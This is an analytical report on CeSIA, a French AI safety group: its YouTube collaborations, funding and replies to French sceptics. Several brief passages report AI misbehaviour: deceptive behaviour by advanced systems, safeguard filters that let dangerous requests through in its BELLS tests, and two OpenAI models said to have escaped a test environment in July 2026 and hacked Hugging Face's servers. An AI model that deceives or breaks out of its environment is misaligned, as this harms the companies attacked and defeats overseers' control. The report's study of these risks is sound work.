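The cost per view is only informative if CeSIA's work caused the views. CeSIA does not say who approached whom, or whether Ego had already chosen the subject. If Ego was going to make the video anyway, CeSIA made it more accurate and perhaps less bleak, but the video would have received most of its 4 million views without CeSIA.

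French YouTubers also make such videos without any known help from CeSIA. *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime* (JulienG, 2026), an essay on the French open-source site LinuxFr, criticises one by the channel The Flares about a superintelligence called Omni. JulienG found the video carefully written and well made, but objected to its assumption that a single AI would spread everywhere and pursue a single goal. He argued that copies of such a system would have to coordinate and might diverge, and that a goal the system could satisfy would give it no reason to seize everything. The second objection applies equally to the paperclip factory story, which only works because the machine never has enough paperclips.

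An adviser who knows the research can help with objections like these by asking a creator to explain why the machine's goal has no limit, or to say that other outcomes are possible. Twenty hours is enough for several rounds of comments on a script, but probably not enough to get someone with no interest in AI risk to produce a major video about it.

The evidence that CeSIA changed a creator's message is strongest for IA Mania, because CeSIA says his videos were more favourable to rapid AI development before they worked together. If his video would otherwise have had the opposite message, CeSIA's advice greatly changed what his viewers heard. At most 25,000 people saw the video, the smallest reported audience.

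A funder could allow for this by counting only the videos that would not have existed otherwise. If those videos made up a quarter of the 2 million views in CeSIA's median forecast, the project would cost 7.2 cents per additional view, more than CeSIA's estimate for Kurzgesagt. The other 1.5 million views would still be of better videos, though improving a video is worth less than adding a new one. The same discount might apply to Kurzgesagt, which could have made some of its videos without the sponsorship.

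### The risks CeSIA saw

CeSIA acknowledged several ways the work could go wrong, and worried most about frightening viewers. Research on communication suggests that frightening messages can make people defensive or passive unless they also hear about something that would help, so CeSIA planned to advise creators on tone as well as facts. Suggesting something helpful is harder for AI than for smoking, because a smoker can quit. Someone who has just watched a video about an AI catastrophe can join a Discord server or write to a member of parliament, but has little direct control over the danger.

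The arrangement also gives creators final control over their videos, so they may simplify too much, get technical details wrong or present the subject in a way CeSIA dislikes. CeSIA expected about one video in six to fall below its standards and was prepared to accept that, or to choose creators more selectively if it became a problem. The estimate was little more than a guess because CeSIA had completed so few collaborations. It also doesn't account for how many people watch each video, which determines the damage. One misleading video with Ego's audience would get 160 times as many views as an excellent one with IA Mania's.

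CeSIA acknowledged that substantial expert help can count as a "material connection", which advertising rules in the United States and many other countries require people to disclose. It considered the risk minimal because it worked for free and creators credited it in their descriptions. Ego's description, as reproduced by Human Coders, starts by thanking CeSIA and links to its website and Discord server. A viewer who opened it would learn that CeSIA had helped, but not that it had suggested angles or tried to change the tone. CeSIA wants to influence public opinion, so this involvement is probably worth disclosing more clearly.

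### TF1 and the spread to other media

CeSIA hoped that popular videos would also draw the attention of traditional media. After Ego's video, TF1, France's main television channel, asked CeSIA for what the proposal calls an "internal presentation", and a company that makes television documentaries also got in touch. Segerie writes in his CV that CeSIA "appeared on TF1", and adds "Innovation Days" in brackets. Both most likely refer to the same event, a talk to people at TF1 that was not broadcast. Journalists and producers may have attended, which could matter for later coverage, but the talk does not count as a broadcast interview.

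French journalists sometimes treat YouTubers as authorities. Blanchard analysed 176 press articles from 2016 to 2022 that mentioned creators from a sample of 14 science channels. In 54 of them (31%), the YouTuber appeared as an expert who guided the debate or settled a question. A single creator accounted for 25 of those 54 articles, and several never appeared as experts. Ego was not in the sample. The results suggest that only a few well-known YouTubers can get an argument into the newspapers.

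### What became of the proposal

CeSIA does not seem to have received the grant through Manifund. In about May 2025, after the application had closed, the donor Anton Makiievskyi asked CeSIA to reopen it and offered to fund it. CeSIA thanked him enthusiastically, but about a month later its Manifund account held only $7, left over from a $10 deposit. A September copy of the proposal was still marked "Not funded", with $0 raised, though that copy comes from a test version of the website and may have been out of date. Makiievskyi could also have given the money directly.

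CeSIA had planned to use the grant to compare science channels with commentary channels, technical explanations with social ones, and long videos with short ones. It would also have analysed viewers' comments, tracked mentions in other media and published a report. With only a few videos, chance differences between audiences would have hidden the effect of the format. The comments and media mentions might still have shown what viewers understood, which view counts don't measure.

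There is little sign that a larger creator programme followed. Segerie's 2026 CV lists three tracks of work, none of which is a creator programme, and its media section still lists one collaboration on a video with 4 million views.

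## How has CeSIA answered French sceptics of catastrophic AI risk?

CeSIA has answered French sceptics mainly through the examples it chooses and the people it invites, and it seldom argues with a named researcher. Sceptics say that catastrophic scenarios are science fiction, that they distract people from the harm AI already does, or that caution would make France fall behind in a race with the United States and China. These objections come from different groups, and an answer to one can annoy another. A vivid account of machines escaping control might persuade an official that the danger is real, but convince a sociologist that CeSIA is helping AI companies advertise.

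### "AI Science, not Science Fiction"

Some of France's best-known AI researchers do not believe that machines could escape human control. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, wrote *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017) about the singularity, a supposed moment when machines overtake people and improve themselves. He considered it closer to a religious story than a scientific prediction. Luc Julia, who helped create the voice assistant Siri, called his 2019 book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). He sees AI as a set of specialised tools that people choose how to use.

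Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He expected machines to surpass people one day, but not for years or even decades. He also thought people who imagine machines taking over are projecting human nature onto them.

LeCun and Julia both sat on the French government's AI Commission, as did Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral AI. The economist Philippe Aghion and the former telecoms executive Anne Bouverot chaired the commission. In the introduction to *AI* (2024), the commission says that AI is not new, since it dates back to the 1950s, and describes it as a range of digital tools that are already everywhere, but it calls generative AI a major turning point.

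A counter-report by critics attacked the Commission's answer to whether people should fear AI, but it should not be counted as CeSIA's reply. CeSIA started work only in the month the Commission published its report, and neither its 2024 list of activities nor Segerie's CV mentions the counter-report.

Bouverot later prepared the AI Action Summit as Macron's special envoy. She said beforehand that there was no evidence that an AI system could escape human control, and the agenda did not mention the possibility. Safety, the main subject of the first summit in Britain, became one of five themes.

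*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". By RUSI's account, the summit's organisers played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI, sidelined the 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, and left out any follow-up with companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. The slogan was an odd choice for an event that gave so little room to a scientific report. RUSI is plainly a critic of the summit, but its complaints about the programme are easy to check.

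CeSIA's round tables were an official side event of the summit, and CeSIA says the final report of the summit's expert consultation cited its contribution 11 times. This had little visible effect on the main programme. RUSI notes that the side events catered to all interests, so the organisers could include CeSIA without changing their own message.

### Why CeSIA prefers examples to theory

When sceptics dismiss catastrophic AI risk as science fiction, CeSIA usually points to failures that researchers have already demonstrated. It avoids the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a very intelligent machine to be wise or kind. It implies that a machine could be brilliant at chemistry and still have making paperclips as its only goal.

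The thesis that intelligence does not determine goals would not rebut LeCun, who could accept it and conclude that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. To answer him, CeSIA would need to add the argument from the paperclip story, that even a machine with no desire to dominate would seize resources and resist being switched off. A listener who suspected that the risk was science fiction would then have heard two abstract arguments and no evidence.

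A filter that lets a dangerous request through is much easier to explain. With BELLS, its test of such filters, CeSIA could point to results for products that companies use. It also concluded from these results that researchers had missed many weaknesses and were probably still missing some.

The BELLS results are evidence that people can misuse a model despite its safeguards, but not that a model would resist the people running it. A sceptic can also treat each failure as a bug that a company will fix. To argue that today's failures could lead to catastrophe, CeSIA needs some theory of why they would persist or get worse as systems become more capable.

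CeSIA, too, has gone beyond demonstrated facts. In 2024 it explored "constructability", the idea that people might build a general AI from ordinary readable code instead of training a neural network whose workings nobody fully understands. CeSIA called this "obviously very exploratory" but thought it could be safer if it worked. The idea gave the team something hopeful to present, though Julia would be unlikely to consider it less speculative than the singularity.

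### Which objections survived 2026?

The objections that depended on what AI could not do are now out of date. In May 2026, CeSIA reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, in collaboration with Mozilla, which develops it. Britain's AI Security Institute rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the most powerful model it had tested for offensive hacking, and OpenAI then restricted the model to accredited defenders. Julia's description of AI as a box of specialised tools poorly fits models that can find software vulnerabilities, write essays and answer medical questions.

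Bouverot's statement that there was no evidence of AI escaping control was already debatable in early 2025, since the signatories of the Red Lines call could cite deceptive behaviour by advanced systems a few months later. It became untenable in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's servers. The summit's organisers had treated this kind of escape as fiction, though it was not loss of control in the full sense.

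LeCun's point about human nature is harder to test. An AI system with no wish to dominate can still break out of a test environment if its task is easier to finish outside, so the escape doesn't refute him on motives. But it does make motives matter less, because hacking harms a company just as much whether or not the attacker wants to dominate.

### Distraction and marketing

Ganascia also criticised the technology companies, comparing them to arsonist firefighters who start a fire and then offer to put it out. The sociologist Antonio Casilli argued in *En attendant les robots* (2019) that fantasies of full automation hide the many poorly paid people who label data and correct AI systems. On this view, talk about what machines may do one day draws attention away from the people doing the work now.

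In *Les risques de l'IA*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), Pajot (2024) treats extinction and the singularity as narratives that shape AI policy. This approach is useful for asking who gains from a warning, but it cannot settle whether the warning is correct, since a company may profit from a well-founded fear.

CeSIA partly agrees with this criticism. In May 2026 it complained that AI companies expose everyone to hacking and then make everyone dependent on them for protection. This is close to Ganascia's image of the arsonist firefighter, although Ganascia thinks the danger is imaginary. CeSIA also asks for measures that the companies would find expensive, such as independent audits and stronger legal liability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it does their marketing.

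The objection is more awkward for CeSIA when it concerns competition between companies. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and CeSIA's concern about open-source AI applies more to companies that release their models, as Mistral and Meta have done, than to those that keep them closed. A French critic could reasonably say that CeSIA's advice would help American companies, even if none of them had asked for it.

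CeSIA has mostly answered the charge that talk of catastrophic risk distracts from present harms by writing about those harms itself. One issue of its newsletter, *Cerveaux affamés* ("Starved brains"), covered AI in schools and a court ruling against Meta. Other issues covered autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the mental health of minors. When CeSIA criticised delays in applying the EU's AI Act, it cited deepfakes and automated scams as evidence of the harm the delays cause.

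The distraction charge is partly a factual claim, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both at once, but weaker evidence about parliaments and funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose.

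Laurence Devillers, an AI professor at the Sorbonne, signed the Red Lines call, which suggests that the French division is not complete. Much of her work concerns the ethics of how machines affect people, including their emotions. She could support bans on dangerous uses of AI without giving up that work, which is the kind of cooperation CeSIA wanted.

A critic could say that CeSIA finds the risks its donors expect it to find. Several of its funders specialise in catastrophic risks, and Berthet co-founded the French branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and in which many people consider AI a leading danger. CeSIA listed its main funders in its 2024 announcement but did not discuss effective altruism there. It would probably do better to explain the connection directly, because opponents can easily find it themselves.

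### The race

French officials have also talked about losing control, but in a different sense. At an Assemblée nationale hearing on 26 March 2024, the Commission's co-chairs said the choice was between taking up the challenge of AI and losing control of the future, by which they meant that France would depend on technology made by others. A senator at the hearing quoted their call to "accelerate, amplify, generalise" the use of AI in public services, and said her colleagues believed AI could make those services more efficient and more human.

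After the Paris summit, Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told another Assemblée nationale hearing that AI could strengthen France's competitiveness and international influence. The government was promoting €109 billion of planned investment. The fear in this position is that a rival will ignore any limits France accepts.

CeSIA replied most directly to the government in the newsletter issue on its OpinionWay survey, which contrasted public opinion with Macron's promise to accelerate. It also objected to France's support for the "Digital Omnibus", an EU regulation that postpones the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by nearly two years. Public support makes caution easier for a politician to defend, but it does not lower the economic cost, and a majority that wants slower development could still dislike the result.

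*The New York Times* had reported that the White House was considering government accreditation of AI models before companies could sell them. CeSIA made a better argument in the same essay by writing that if even Washington was thinking about tighter rules, France had leverage at the G7. This weakens the claim that Europe would be acting alone, although the American plan was only under consideration.

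CeSIA's main solution to the problem is international agreements, because a ban that applies to everyone leaves no country behind. Segerie lists two 2025 papers on related questions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which he wrote with Charles Martinet, Bengio and others, is about countries developing advanced AI together. The other is about which areas of technical safety geopolitical rivals could cooperate on. Joint development might appeal to a French official who would never accept a pause, since France would still be developing AI. But it would also add another competitor unless the partners agreed on limits.

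### Round tables, talks and the Senate

Few direct exchanges between CeSIA and its French opponents are documented. Most of the arguments above come from separate books, interviews and newsletters, whose authors don't answer each other. The better-documented confrontations don't involve CeSIA, though Bengio, who took part in some of them, has supported its campaigns. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he mentions many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun" and responds to objections he had met since he began warning the public. Ifri announced a dialogue between Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who also warns about AI, in *AI and Systemic Risks*.

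The closest CeSIA came to answering the sceptics was the Turing Dialogues, a series of round tables that led up to the Paris summit. CeSIA had told donors that it might accidentally polarise the public debate. It wrote that AI ethics and AI safety were "somewhat divided" and that it was "seeing sparks of this happening in France", so it invited experts from different fields and with different beliefs to discuss AI together.

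Mistral AI took part, along with the OECD, Mozilla and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. So did the French data protection authority (CNIL), the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and the national testing laboratory (LNE). CeSIA also presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of these organisations. Mistral's participation matters because Mensch has openly dismissed talk of superhuman AI. But most of the named participants are companies, regulators and technical bodies. The CNIL is the closest to the concerns of AI ethics, and none is a trade union or a group that campaigns against surveillance. CeSIA named the organisations but not the speakers, so outsiders cannot tell how much the participants disagreed.

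Segerie has also spoken to smaller audiences. On 12 February 2026 he gave an evening talk at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, the 32nd session of a seminar series. The announcement, ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026), starts with biotechnology that people could use for good or harm and with AI agents that deceive. It then turns to the race towards superintelligence and the difficulty of aligning powerful models with human values. CeSIA's preference for concrete cases seems to affect mainly how a talk begins, at least when the audience has chosen to come.

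Segerie has also given two presentations at the Palais du Luxembourg, the seat of the Senate, at least one of them in front of the AI minister. He gives no dates and does not call them hearings. Senators often host conferences in the building, so these may have been invited talks rather than formal committee testimony. Either way, they put CeSIA's case before people who could act on it, which a seminar or a video may not do.

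### The official tone in late 2026

Official language changed gradually. According to an Assemblée nationale record, the opening speaker at a hearing by Parliament's science office on 2 April 2026 said that advances in AI could be dizzying, but then listed fears about jobs, the environment and copyright. That spring, France, which had hung up banners about science fiction fifteen months earlier, made work towards "an international consensus on AI safety" one of its digital priorities for the G7.

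A small amount of funding followed. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from the CNRS's scientific information service, reports that the national computer science institute Inria was starting a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems. The investment promoted at the Paris summit was about 8,000 times as large, though most of it was private.

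In October, the Green member of the European Parliament David Cormand spoke of "an existential risk for our civilisation and our democracy" in a debate shown on France 24 and the two parliamentary channels (Poussart, 2026, *il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation et notre démocratie*). Cormand is an opposition politician, and a risk to democracy is not the same as human extinction. The debate also covered whether Europe had been too cautious in adopting the AI Act, so the argument about the race continued. Later that month, the foreign minister discussed an unprecedented series of events on AI at the UN Security Council (Puel, 2026, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*).

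Present harms remained part of the debate. In November, a commission of France's Council for AI and Digital Technology drew attention to the risks of everyday generative AI, which nearly half of the population uses regularly, according to CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*. On 4 December, Devillers warned on the Senate's television channel of "major risks" if AI lacks safeguards. Jourdin (2026) introduced her in *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs* with questions that included whether AI could escape its creators, a topic Bouverot had left off the summit's agenda.

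Macron invited researchers, practitioners and industrialists to the Élysée for a meeting on AI "sécurité" on 9 November, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). CeSIA uses the word to mean safety, but the publication's English edition translated it as "security", so Macron may have wanted to discuss mainly protection against hackers and hostile states.
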